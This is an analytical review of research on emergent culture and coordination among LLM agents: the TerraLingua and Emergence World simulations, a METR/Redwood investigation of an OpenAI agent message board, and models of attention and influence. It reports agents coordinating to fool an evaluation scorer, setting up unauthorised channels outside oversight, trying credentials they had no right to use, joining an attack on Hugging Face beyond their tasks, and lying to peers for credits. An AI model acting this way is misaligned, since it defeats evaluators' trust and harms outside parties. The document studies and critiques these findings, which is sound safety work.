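Researchers at Cognizant, an IT services company, and the University of Texas at Austin built the first, *TerraLingua* (2026), on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, some of which contain food. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using the same fairly small DeepSeek model. An agent begins with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step, so it starves after 50 steps if it finds no food. It dies after 100 steps even if it keeps finding food. It can give energy to a neighbour, take energy from a neighbour, or spend energy to create a child with a slightly altered copy of its own personality.

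Agents see only what is near them, and their messages reach only agents within the same range. Each agent carries a short note to itself from one step to the next. Agents can also create "artifacts", named texts that stay in the world for as long as the agent that wrote them chooses, even forever.

### How a record reaches agents that never met its author

In one case that the researchers traced, an agent left markers on the grid to keep track of its own route. Other agents later used them to get their bearings, find food and coordinate exploration. A record of this kind travels from author to reader as follows:

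1. The author creates the record on the square where it is standing.
2. An agent that passes nearby sees the record's name and position.
3. If the agent steps onto that square, the software adds the text to its prompt.
4. The agent chooses its next action with the text in view, and can copy the information into its own note and take it away.

The agent that wrote a record doesn't have to be nearby, or even alive, for any of this to happen. It also loses control of the text, since any agent on the record's square can edit it, carry it off or destroy it. Moving a record can make it wrong because agents measure positions from where they stand, so "food at (6,6)" points to the right square only if it is read where it was written. Even there, the record may be out of date because another agent has already eaten the food.

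Texts in TerraLingua can affect events only through the agents who read them. One artifact, called an energy sharing hub, offered to transfer 10 units to anyone who activated it, but a text can't move energy. In another, called FoodWarning1, an agent wrote that there was little food in the south. The agent stated in its private reasoning that the aim was to keep competitors away. The paper doesn't report whether anyone believed the warning.

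Agents also wrote rules. At step 2,603 of one run, an agent wrote a record called "command beacon" that ordered all agents to report to a certain square and threatened those that refused. Others answered with manifestos for independence, and at step 2,790 an agent wrote a new record demanding obedience. Since no agent lives longer than 100 steps, that agent was not yet alive at step 2,603. It may have read the earlier orders, heard about them, or come up with similar language independently. Whether the commands became a norm depends on whether agents obeyed them or punished those that didn't, which the paper doesn't report. The researchers had also given every agent a dominance score as part of its personality, so some domineering behavior was to be expected.

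### What happened when agents couldn't read the records

The strongest test of whether records mattered was a version of the world in which agents could write records but not read them. The researchers ran this version and seven others five times each. A Claude model then inferred which earlier records each agent had drawn on, based on the information the agent had when it wrote. These links form chains, and the last column below gives the length of the longest chain in each run, averaged over runs.

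| Version | Average length of run (steps) | Records per agent | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Records unreadable | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
| No suggestions about what to do | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

Chains were more than three times as long when agents could read the records, even though those runs were shorter on average. This is good evidence that records influenced later authors. But a chain of 51 is surprisingly long for a world in which no agent could read the records. Agents could still remember their own records and hear about others' in messages, and the Claude model may also have mistaken similarity for influence. Hiding the records also simplified the agents' task, which the researchers suggest is why these populations lasted longer.

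Agents that couldn't read records also took energy from one another more often, and their groups showed the least division of labour and shared memory. Yet the Claude models that labelled the logs found more norms per community in this version than in any other, after adjusting for community size. The researchers infer that agents passed norms on by talking but could not preserve them. That is plausible, but a count of norms doesn't show how long they lasted.

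On average, 41% of the agents in a community read its records, compared with 6% of agents outside it. The researchers see this as a sign that groups developed their own shared memory. Geography could produce much the same gap, because the researchers identified communities largely by which agents met, talked and exchanged things. Agents that live around the same square are likely both to meet and to read the records left there.

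The researchers conclude that culture can accumulate among AI agents if the population survives, records remain readable, and agents are neither overloaded nor pushed too hard to create. When the researchers urged agents in the prompt to be creative, the agents wrote 9.62 records each but neglected to find food, and the population died out after 108 steps on average. The researchers also argue that culture grows through shared records rather than longer individual memories. The table only partly supports this, since agents with longer memories produced the longest chains, in less than half the time.

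Even in the standard version, only 0.4% of records scored above 3 out of 5 for novelty, and most scored zero. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), which presents TerraLingua as a way for organisations to study agents before deploying them, gives more space to the farewell notes and power struggles than to the repetitive greetings and food reports.

### Emergence World

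Emergence AI, a start-up that makes AI for businesses, gave its agents more elaborate institutions. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents have over 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, publishing blog posts and paying one another. They keep a log of events, a diary and notes on their relationships.

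Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant.

Any agent can propose a law. It passes if 70% of all agents support it, with the proposer counted in favour. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, then carries out the decision, which can mean amending the constitution or creating or removing an agent. According to *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's web article about the experiment, an agent called Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also lets agents vote to exile a member, but they must write the law as computer code, which leaves less room for interpretation.

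Four towns ran on a single model each. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The ten roles, the rules and the starting conditions were the same everywhere. These are the results after 15 days, with Emergence AI's totals for crimes, which means successful punches, thefts and arsons:

| Town | Agents still alive | Articles added to the constitution | Crimes |
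|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, and they all died within seven days because they failed to do what they needed to survive.

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they give figures for only one run of each, so readers cannot tell how much the numbers vary by chance. The count of violations in the mixed town is also uncertain, since their breakdown by agent lists 237 rather than 352.

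### Where the laws and the crimes came from

On their first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures that the paper says they proposed "spontaneously". One was a tax on inactive agents, proposed by an agent called Flora, whose prompt instructed it to push for taxes and penalties and contained the words "the economy should punish inaction". Another required research claims to be testable, but the constitution supplied by the designers already barred recognition of any discovery without verifiable evidence. The designers thus provided much of the content of these two laws. The choice of model also mattered, because Grok and GPT-5-mini agents with the same roles added nothing to their constitutions.

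In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour, which Emergence AI calls a rubber-stamp dynamic. The voting rule may exaggerate the agreement. In a town of ten, a proposal passes automatically once six agents join the proposer. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal. If voting stopped once a proposal passed, about three agents never had a chance to vote against a typical law.

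The crime totals count only three acts that the designers had built in and prohibited, so they don't measure dishonesty or whether agents obeyed the laws they had passed. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against payment records. In the Claude town, they found 18 cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. Some of these were the same lie told to several neighbours. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade something for a vote, but the researchers could confirm only two such deals across all five towns. One involved no credits, and in the other the recipient returned the payment.

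The designers also made crime tempting. Agents had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to satisfy it, though it also said that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". In the Grok town, Blackbox, whose role was to gather secrets and "take what you can", threw the first punch at Anchor, whose role was to stir up conflict, including by physical confrontation. Anchor hit back, shouting about complacency, which its prompt had called "the enemy". Claude agents in the same roles committed no crimes, so the prompts alone don't explain the violence. The experiment compares how models respond to a scenario that invites conflict, and the models might differ less in an ordinary workplace.

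### Waiting for an agent that never came

After most residents of the mixed town had died, the survivors proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Because of this mistaken record, the survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol and a law about restoring the town's history, and the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything.

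Once the official status showed that Lux was coming, no agent had to persuade the others of it. The survivors might have made some of these preparations anyway, since they wanted a new member. But the case illustrates how much influence a record keeper can have. Here the record keeper was a program that the designers ran, and it had no stake in the town.

Lovely also published a statistical study of the town that cited four earlier papers by residents, one of them by Kade. Explicit citations are better evidence that agents used one another's work than the inferred links in TerraLingua, although an agent can cite a paper without changing its mind.

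### Orderly agents in a disorderly town

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The change looks much less dramatic in the paper's own data. The two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and Kade committed all three.

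Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had been setting fire to buildings for days. After Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened it once and stole from it twice. Nobody had burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so the two towns differed in what happened to Kade as well as in the norms around it. Kade's threat and thefts look more like retaliation, or a crude sanction for arson, than a new habit of stealing. If Kade had learned that theft was acceptable, it would probably have stolen from agents that had not harmed it.

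The change in the Grok agents was larger. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, although elsewhere they describe the same town as having "a high-violation majority". By their count, Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 91% of the violations there, so most residents were fairly orderly. Another possible explanation is that chains of retaliation ended sooner in the mixed town because it had only three Grok agents. Such chains made fights grow in the Grok town, where each agent that tended to hit back lived among nine others that did the same.

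Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off, which the paper suggests might reflect restraint within the population. But according to Emergence AI, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths alone may explain the change.

A fairer test of whether agents learn bad norms from their neighbours would hold the provocation constant. For example, researchers could have a rogue agent burn down a Claude agent's home in several otherwise peaceful Claude towns and several mixed ones, then compare how often the victim steals and from whom. Emergence World can already simulate a rogue agent, so this would mainly require more runs.

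## The message board that OpenAI's agents built, July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a message board that nobody had planned and made up rules for using it as they went, whereas the towns in Emergence World came with a town hall, a constitution and a voting rule. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended them to work in isolation. The agents that found the board used it mainly to look for ways to deceive the test's automated scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

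The fullest account of the board is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. They also had about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs, including the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author.

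### Why the agents had something to discuss

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked whether any other agent had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board was already about five hours old, but the founder didn't know about it, and the new board soon became far more popular. The founder doesn't seem to have realised that it had started anything. It remarked in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

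Excluding files, 53% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify were for sharing information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and 5% were for coordinating who did what. At least a third were replies that named a sender or recipient, so the agents conversed much more than those on Moltbook.

One reason for the difference is that these agents needed help. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. So unlike the typical agent in the test, most of the board's members were stuck. A single trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all, which gave them a stronger reason to cooperate than players have in a public goods game.

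### How mailboxes caught on

By the evening of 9 July, the board's main list had become too long to read comfortably, so some agents created mailboxes, separate places where others could leave them messages. Wijk and colleagues traced how this practice began. Two of the agents involved, whose names ended in E and B, were working on the same task.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 21:13 UTC | An agent creates a mailbox and announces it. No agent ever posts in it. |
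| About five hours later | E creates an inbox and posts a note asking others to leave replies there. |
| A few minutes later | E wants to write to B, finds that B has no inbox, and posts an ordinary message instead. |
| About five hours after E created its inbox | B leaves a message in it. B later creates an inbox too, and E uses it. |
| About eight hours after E created its inbox | Another agent creates one. Seven minutes later, a further agent inspects it and copies the format. The copy eventually holds 124 entries. |

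By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes, according to a rough automated count.

The agents' reasoning helps distinguish copying from independent invention. E reasoned that mailboxes were not the existing convention and that it might introduce them. Wijk and colleagues believe E had not taken the idea from the first mailbox. The agent that copied the format, by contrast, explicitly decided to follow the new convention. Copies of one model often respond alike, so it isn't surprising that two agents facing the same clutter thought of the same remedy within hours of each other.

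But having the same idea separately was not enough to establish a convention. A mailbox is useful only if others write to it, so the first one was useless even though it functioned as well as E's. As in any convention, the choice depended on what the partner did, and even E went back to the old practice when B had no inbox.

Mailboxes had a real advantage over the crowded main list, so choosing them was not arbitrary in the way that choosing M or Q was. The label was more arbitrary. The first agent called its creation a "mailbox", E called its own an "inbox", and the agent that copied the format also used "inbox". E's version may have succeeded because E invited replies from any agent and had a regular partner in B, whereas the first agent had asked one particular agent to post a result. Two cases are too few to be sure.

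### Holds, vetoes and owners

Agents also had to avoid undoing one another's work on shared files and tools. An agent could post a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or a VETO to block an action another agent had proposed. Some resources had an owner, and only that agent was supposed to change them.

These rules held up well in one emergency. A shared file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, asking in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It recalled that another agent had waited before acting in a similar emergency, so it announced a countdown to give others a chance to object, and restored the file when none did. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and agreed to make no changes of its own. The teammate's reliance on the earlier case is much like the use of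 precedent that Lewis described.

A veto worked much less well when another agent announced a higher-stakes plan. The agent said it would go ahead unless someone objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds. No one replied, so it went ahead. This technically followed the rule but defeated its purpose, since few agents could have read and considered the message in time.

Agents also ignored holds. One discovered that someone had changed a shared repository despite its hold, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto. Another chose to respect a hold even though it noticed that many agents were violating it. Complying when so many others didn't looks more like obeying an instruction than following a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

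Wijk and colleagues describe agents complaining about violations and apologising for false alarms, but give no example of agents penalising one that broke a hold. The complaints and apologies are evidence that agents expected one another to follow the rules. Without an example of a penalty, it is hard to tell how much those expectations affected agents that would rather have ignored them.

The board's rules sometimes restrained agents. One agent asked for consent before emailing a real person to request access to data, and complied when another vetoed the email as social engineering. But agents could also treat the board as the only authority that mattered. One agent obtained login credentials it had no right to use, then reasoned that it was free to try them because nobody had placed a hold on them.

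### Signed messages

Any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. An agent called CDA, an important coordinator that day, then announced that future go-aheads would need a cryptographic signature. Such signatures let readers check that a message came from the agent that first claimed a name, but not whether that agent is trustworthy.

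CDA posted the key needed to check its signatures, and within about two hours and twenty minutes 18 other agents had posted their own keys. The 19 agents signed 429 messages that day, and CDA signed 90 of them. The effective number of sources calculated from these figures is about 10, so no agent dominated signing.

Signing messages seems to have spread faster than mailboxes, possibly because an agent whose orders others already followed had required it. However, some agents may not have checked the signatures they received. Wijk and colleagues found several that did, but also one that apparently acted on a signed message without checking.

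### How far one coordinator's assignments spread

The agent that became the board's main organiser arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget for working on it. The founder sent it detailed notes, and it began dividing work among other agents.

This coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. The percentages are uncertain because they compare counts made in two different ways. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* gives the total as 196 assignments.

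Agents often passed on parts of their assignments to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator made 196 assignments, so it could have given work directly to at most 16% of the 1,200 agents on the board, and delegation by other agents probably extended its reach.

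But the agents that received assignments were not necessarily influenced by them. Many were already working on the projects that the coordinator assigned, and some might have done the same work anyway. One line of experiments provides better evidence of influence. It had largely stopped on the morning of 9 July, and it resumed after the coordinator made it a priority and appointed agents to lead it. Even so, there was no comparison group, and another agent might have restarted the experiments if the coordinator had not.

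Wijk and colleagues also tried to measure influence across the whole board. They had a language model rate how much each message changed what its reader did, from 1 to 5, and then squared the ratings. By this measure, the board's traffic was highly concentrated. The method comes closer to measuring influence than counting views or votes. But squaring makes the concentration look greater, because a message rated 5 counts 25 times as much as one rated 1. The ratings also depend on the model's estimate of what the reader would otherwise have done.

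Making an idea easy to use may have mattered as well as having it first. At least three agents appear to have found one technique before the agent whose version spread across the board, but only the later agent seems to have published ready-made code with instructions. Wijk and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why its version spread, but note that errors in their reconstructed times could have put the discoveries in the wrong order.

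### Pressure to give up a task

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The coordinator assigned recruiting to agents that had plenty of time left. These recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to take the risk.

One agent had promised to run such an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective." When the time came, it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had already lost its chance of a good score, that the information would "save hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". The agent was still reluctant to waste its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment.

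This is probably the clearest sign of a norm on the board, because the recruiter appealed to an obligation and the agent cited that obligation against its own interest. But the recruiter's message was not a penalty, and the agent may have been responding to pressure from a persistent correspondent rather than to a rule the group shared.

The sacrifice was also smaller than it first appears, because many recruits believed the scorer would already disqualify them for having seen an improperly obtained answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents had inferred it from a research paper about the test, and hundreds of them spent days on projects based on this mistake. Copies of one model that have read the same paper can't easily correct one another's misreading of it.

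Not every agent put the group first. One proposed a kind of risky experiment that several others tried. It cancelled its own test shortly before its turn because it decided that the group had enough evidence and that the danger to its own task was too great. But Wijk and colleagues noticed little free-riding on the board. Unlike in Axelrod's game, free-riders had no way to multiply in the few days the board was active.

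### How nearly everyone joined the attack

On 11 July, the agents on the board shifted their attention to Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. In total, about 700 agents took part, including some that found the board later.

This near-unanimity may reflect agents following the majority. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents also had a common goal. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Agents could give several reasons, and the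 investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

One way to measure the board's influence on this decision is to compare its members with agents that had the same tasks but never found the board. Wijk and colleagues could not make that comparison because they mostly had records of agents that had used the board. The board clearly made the attack easier, since agents used it to share what they had found.

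Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents stayed out of the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe only one that declined because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another limited its actions on ethical grounds but continued to take part. Between three and six agents across all the records considered alerting a human, and none tried to. The vetoed email shows that agents could object to a plan on the board, but they seldom objected to the attack itself.

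### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time. By early that morning, the eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

The loss of the coordinators is only one possible cause of the drop in activity, and its effect can't be separated from the others. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs, because the agents had not mentioned a shared deadline. The attack had also failed to reveal anything useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out of its systems.

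Coordination continued after those runs. CDA took on an important role on 13 July, just as others had earlier taken over from the agent that dominated assignments on the first full day. Influence was concentrated at any given time, but it moved between agents. Some practices outlasted the agents that invented them. After 13 July, a new group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted signatures from the messages they found there.

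### What the agents brought from training

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In some training and evaluation runs, OpenAI lets models delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool.

OpenAI also found that models had occasionally learned to communicate without this tool. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and agents that found such notes began leaving their own. Training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

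OpenAI says it erased the earlier messages on 6 July, two days before the new board began. The July agents therefore couldn't have learned by reading the old board, but the research model could still have kept habits it acquired in training. Training is probably part of the reason the agents built a board at all. It may also explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily, as one researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues.

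Training explains less about which practices spread. The research model must have been capable of inventing mailboxes from the start, but the first one failed and another agent later copied a successful version. Agents didn't have to invent concepts such as "owner" and "veto", which are common in human organisations, but they had to work out who owned what and how long to wait for a veto, and they did not always agree. Running the same agents again with and without contact would help separate these influences, but OpenAI has deactivated the research model.

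### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and could read only a small part of the material themselves. They left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had used the board. These agents made errors and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they read about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the board's members seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They also could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

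That warning applies to some of the more striking descriptions of the board. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the investigation, as saying that OpenAI had a "complex mini-society of AIs" in its infrastructure. The board did have specialised roles, rules and shared projects. But claims about altruism or obedience depend on interpreting long and often obscure records. The figures for signed messages are more reliable because anyone with the keys can check the signatures.

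OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed the report to quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning, so other passages are paraphrased. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. Evidence on that question comes mainly from OpenAI. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning verbatim.

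### An earlier board on a public wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* later described another board, made up of about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used more than 3,700 names and shared answers to timed research questions, mostly in June 2026. Posting almost stopped on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses registered to OpenAI. The site describes these agents as separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

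If that is right, the July board was not an isolated event. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising several kinds of boards since at least May, and there have been reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. On both the wiki and the July board, agents named themselves after features of their tasks. Similar training may explain this, or it may be an obvious way for an agent without a name to identify itself.

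The wiki posts are public, so researchers can check whether those agents also developed mailboxes, holds or vetoes. But without the agents' reasoning, it will be harder to tell which practices they copied from one another and which they invented separately.

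## Experiments on limited attention and visible popularity, 2023 to 2026

In an experiment, researchers can hide a popularity count, rename an agent or withhold its messages, and see what changes. Nobody could rerun Moltbook or the July message board with such changes to find out why a few agents became so prominent.

### Choosing whom to follow

The first experiments of this kind had language models build a network from scratch. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) replaced the fixed rule in Barabási and Albert's growth model with choices by GPT-3.5. Each new agent saw a randomly ordered list of the existing agents, showing each one's three-character name and number of links, and picked a set number of them to connect to.

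Newcomers gave nearly all their links to a handful of agents, a more extreme result than in real online networks. Popularity was only part of the reason. When the researchers hid the link counts, some agents still collected far more links than others, and latecomers could overtake founders. GPT-3.5 apparently preferred certain names, so the researchers reshuffled the names among the agents at every step to cancel this out.

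| | Names stay the same | Names reshuffled at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Link counts shown | A few agents hold nearly all the links | Hubs of many sizes, with older agents usually ahead |
| Link counts hidden | Large hubs, unrelated to age | Fairly even, as in a random network |

The most extreme hubs therefore formed only when both causes were present. As with the letter "A" in the naming game, a preference the model already had gave some agents an advantage, which visible popularity then increased.

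When names were reshuffled and counts shown, the network still had larger hubs than Barabási and Albert's model would produce. In their model, agents with 100 links are about an eighth as common as agents with 50, but in this network they were about a quarter as common. De Marzo and colleagues also estimated that an agent's chance of gaining a link was roughly proportional to the number it already had. Exact proportionality should produce the smaller hubs of Barabási and Albert's model, so either GPT-3.5's preference for popular agents was slightly stronger than proportional, or the fitted curve describes only part of the network.

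In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) found the same preference in several models, using networks of 200 agents. It was weakest in GPT-3.5, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the best-connected agents so strongly that the networks came to resemble stars. The agents were named by number, and if the numbers followed the order of arrival, a preference for low numbers could have contributed to the hubs.

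The study also tested for homophily. Each of fifty agents had a random hobby, favourite colour and location in the United States, and could form up to five links. With every model, similar agents were linked more often than they would be by chance. A shared favourite colour mattered about as much as a shared hobby, but a shared lucky number mattered much less.

To compare these motives, the researchers removed one of a real person's contacts from a network dataset, then asked a model to play that person and choose between the missing contact and several strangers. For student friendships at three American colleges and phone calls in Andorra, similarity usually affected the choice more than popularity did. But in data from a company of managers and subordinates, all five models favoured people of the other rank. Papachristou and Yuan compare this to employees seeking out managers to advance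 their careers.

The prompts asked the models to choose friends, so the models may have been reproducing patterns of human friendship from their training data. An agent looking for a reliable source of prices might choose quite differently. The choice of model also matters. Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* summarises a later study, *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), in which OpenAI's ChatGPT built the networks most sorted by similarity, Google's Gemini built the most fragmented ones, and Claude and Llama fell in between.

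### From exposure to influence

A link lets one agent hear from another, but the listener may take in little of what it hears. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published a model centred on this difference, which DeGroot's model ignores.

Their model starts from two quantities. The exposure *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s incoming messages that come from agent *j*, with recent messages counting for more. The standing πⱼ measures *j*'s position in the whole network. An agent has high standing if many agents read it, especially agents that have high standing themselves. The influence of *j* on *i* is then

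Cᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ πⱼ)^(1/β) / Σₖ (Wᵢₖ πₖ)^(1/β)

The number β is the width of attention. The bottom of the fraction makes the influences on each reader add up to 1. For a reader with three sources whose exposure multiplied by standing comes to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives these shares:

| Width of attention | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 (narrow) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
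| β = 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 10 (wide) | 34.9% | 33.2% | 31.9% |

A modest lead determines almost everything the reader takes in when attention is narrow, but has almost no effect when attention is wide. If β is 1 and all agents have equal standing, influence equals exposure, as in DeGroot's model.

### How many sources count

As attention becomes very wide, each agent gives equal weight to everyone it reads. If reading is always mutual, influence weights are then proportional to numbers of links, *d*, as in the earlier example of preferential attachment. The effective number of sources is therefore

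N = (Σ dᵢ)² / Σ dᵢ²

In a star of 100 agents, the hub has 99 links and each of the others has one. The links add up to 198 and their squares to 9,900, so the effective number of sources, N, is 198² / 9,900, or about 4. In a ring of 100 agents, each has two links, and N = 200² / 400 = 100. For a star of *n* agents, N = 4(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is below 4 however large the star is, so wide attention can't make up for the concentration of links at the hub.

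In these calculations, agents give no weight to their own opinions. If each agent counted itself as one more source, the star's figure would rise to about 8.5 and the ring's would stay at 100.

Narrow attention can be worse. Liu and colleagues analyse a group in which one agent is everyone else's favourite source and that agent has a favourite of its own. As attention narrows, everyone copies the first agent, which copies the second, so the two end up with half the influence each. More precisely, if no reader gives more than a share *r* of its attention to sources other than its favourite, then

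N ≤ 2 / (1 − r)²

When *r* is at most one half, the effective number of sources is therefore at most 8, however large the group is.

The limit of 8 doesn't depend on the size of the group, but guaranteeing it requires narrower attention in larger groups, because many minor sources can together take up much of an agent's attention. In a group of 100 where everyone can read everyone and each agent's favourite scores at least twice as high as its next choice, a β below about 0.13 guarantees the limit. With 10,000 agents, β has to be below about 0.07.

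The analysis makes the same assumptions about starting estimates as Golub and Jackson's theorem. It also assumes that an agent's opinion doesn't affect who reads it. That assumption would fail on a platform where agents vote for posts they agree with.

### A price on being read

Liu and colleagues propose to limit dominant sources with an "exposure price", which works as follows:

1. Every source starts with a price of 1.
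2. When software divides up a reader's attention, it divides each source's weight by that source's price, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
3. After each round, it multiplies each price by the total attention that the source received, counting one reader's full attention as 1.

If a hub receives the equivalent of 60 readers' full attention, its price rises from 1 to 60. If a source receives only 0.4 of one reader's attention, its price falls to 0.4, which makes its weight 2.5 times as large in the next round. The adjustments stop when every source receives the equivalent of one reader's full attention. All agents then have equal influence, so a group of 100 has 100 effective sources.

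Exact balance isn't possible in every network. In a star where the outer agents read only the hub, no price can reduce the hub's share because they have nobody else to read. Balance is possible if reading is mutual and agents also give weight to their own opinions. But it limits the hub to one reader's worth of attention in total, so each of its 99 neighbours can give it only about 1% and must keep about 99% for its own opinion. The agents would have equal influence but would learn from one another very slowly.

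Equal influence is desirable only if the sources are equally reliable. The price works against any source that attracts a lot of attention, including one that deserves it. Liu and colleagues show that software could instead aim for shares that match each source's accuracy, but this requires knowing how accurate each source is. The price also applies to each source separately, so a person with ten agents could obtain ten shares.

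### Tests of the attention model

β was a setting of the harness, not a property of the language model. Each round, the harness ranked the other agents by their calculated influence on a reader. It added their messages to the reader's prompt in that order until it had covered 90% of the total influence, and withheld the rest. The experiments therefore test what happens when software hides messages, not how narrow a language model's own attention is when it is given every message.

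In one example, four agents had to choose a refuge after a chemical spill. All four knew that Maple Lodge was an official safe site. One agent also knew that the chemical cloud was drifting towards Pine Retreat, another that the road to Maple Lodge had washed out, and a third that Cedar Station had a working radio. The fourth had no private information. With β at 0.1, the harness showed the fourth agent only the message about the cloud, and the agent chose Maple Lodge. With β at 10, the agent received all three messages and correctly chose Cedar Station.

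This problem comes from HiddenBench, a set of puzzles in which agents must pool clues. In the main test, the researchers made the hub give a fixed wrong answer and ignore everyone else. They also adapted Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. Each innocent player had a truthful alibi clue, and the werewolf, placed at the hub, made a false accusation. All the agents in the table ran on a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the researchers repeated each test five times with new problems or games.

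| Test | Version | Correct with narrow attention (β = 0.1) | Correct with wide attention (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, 8 agents | Wrong agent at the hub | 8% | 73% |
| | Wrong agent, with exposure prices | 67% | 60% |
| | No wrong agent | 58% | 72% |
| Werewolf, 6 agents | False accusation from the hub | 0% | 87% |
| | False accusation, with exposure prices | 55% | 48% |
| | No false accusation | 71% | 91% |

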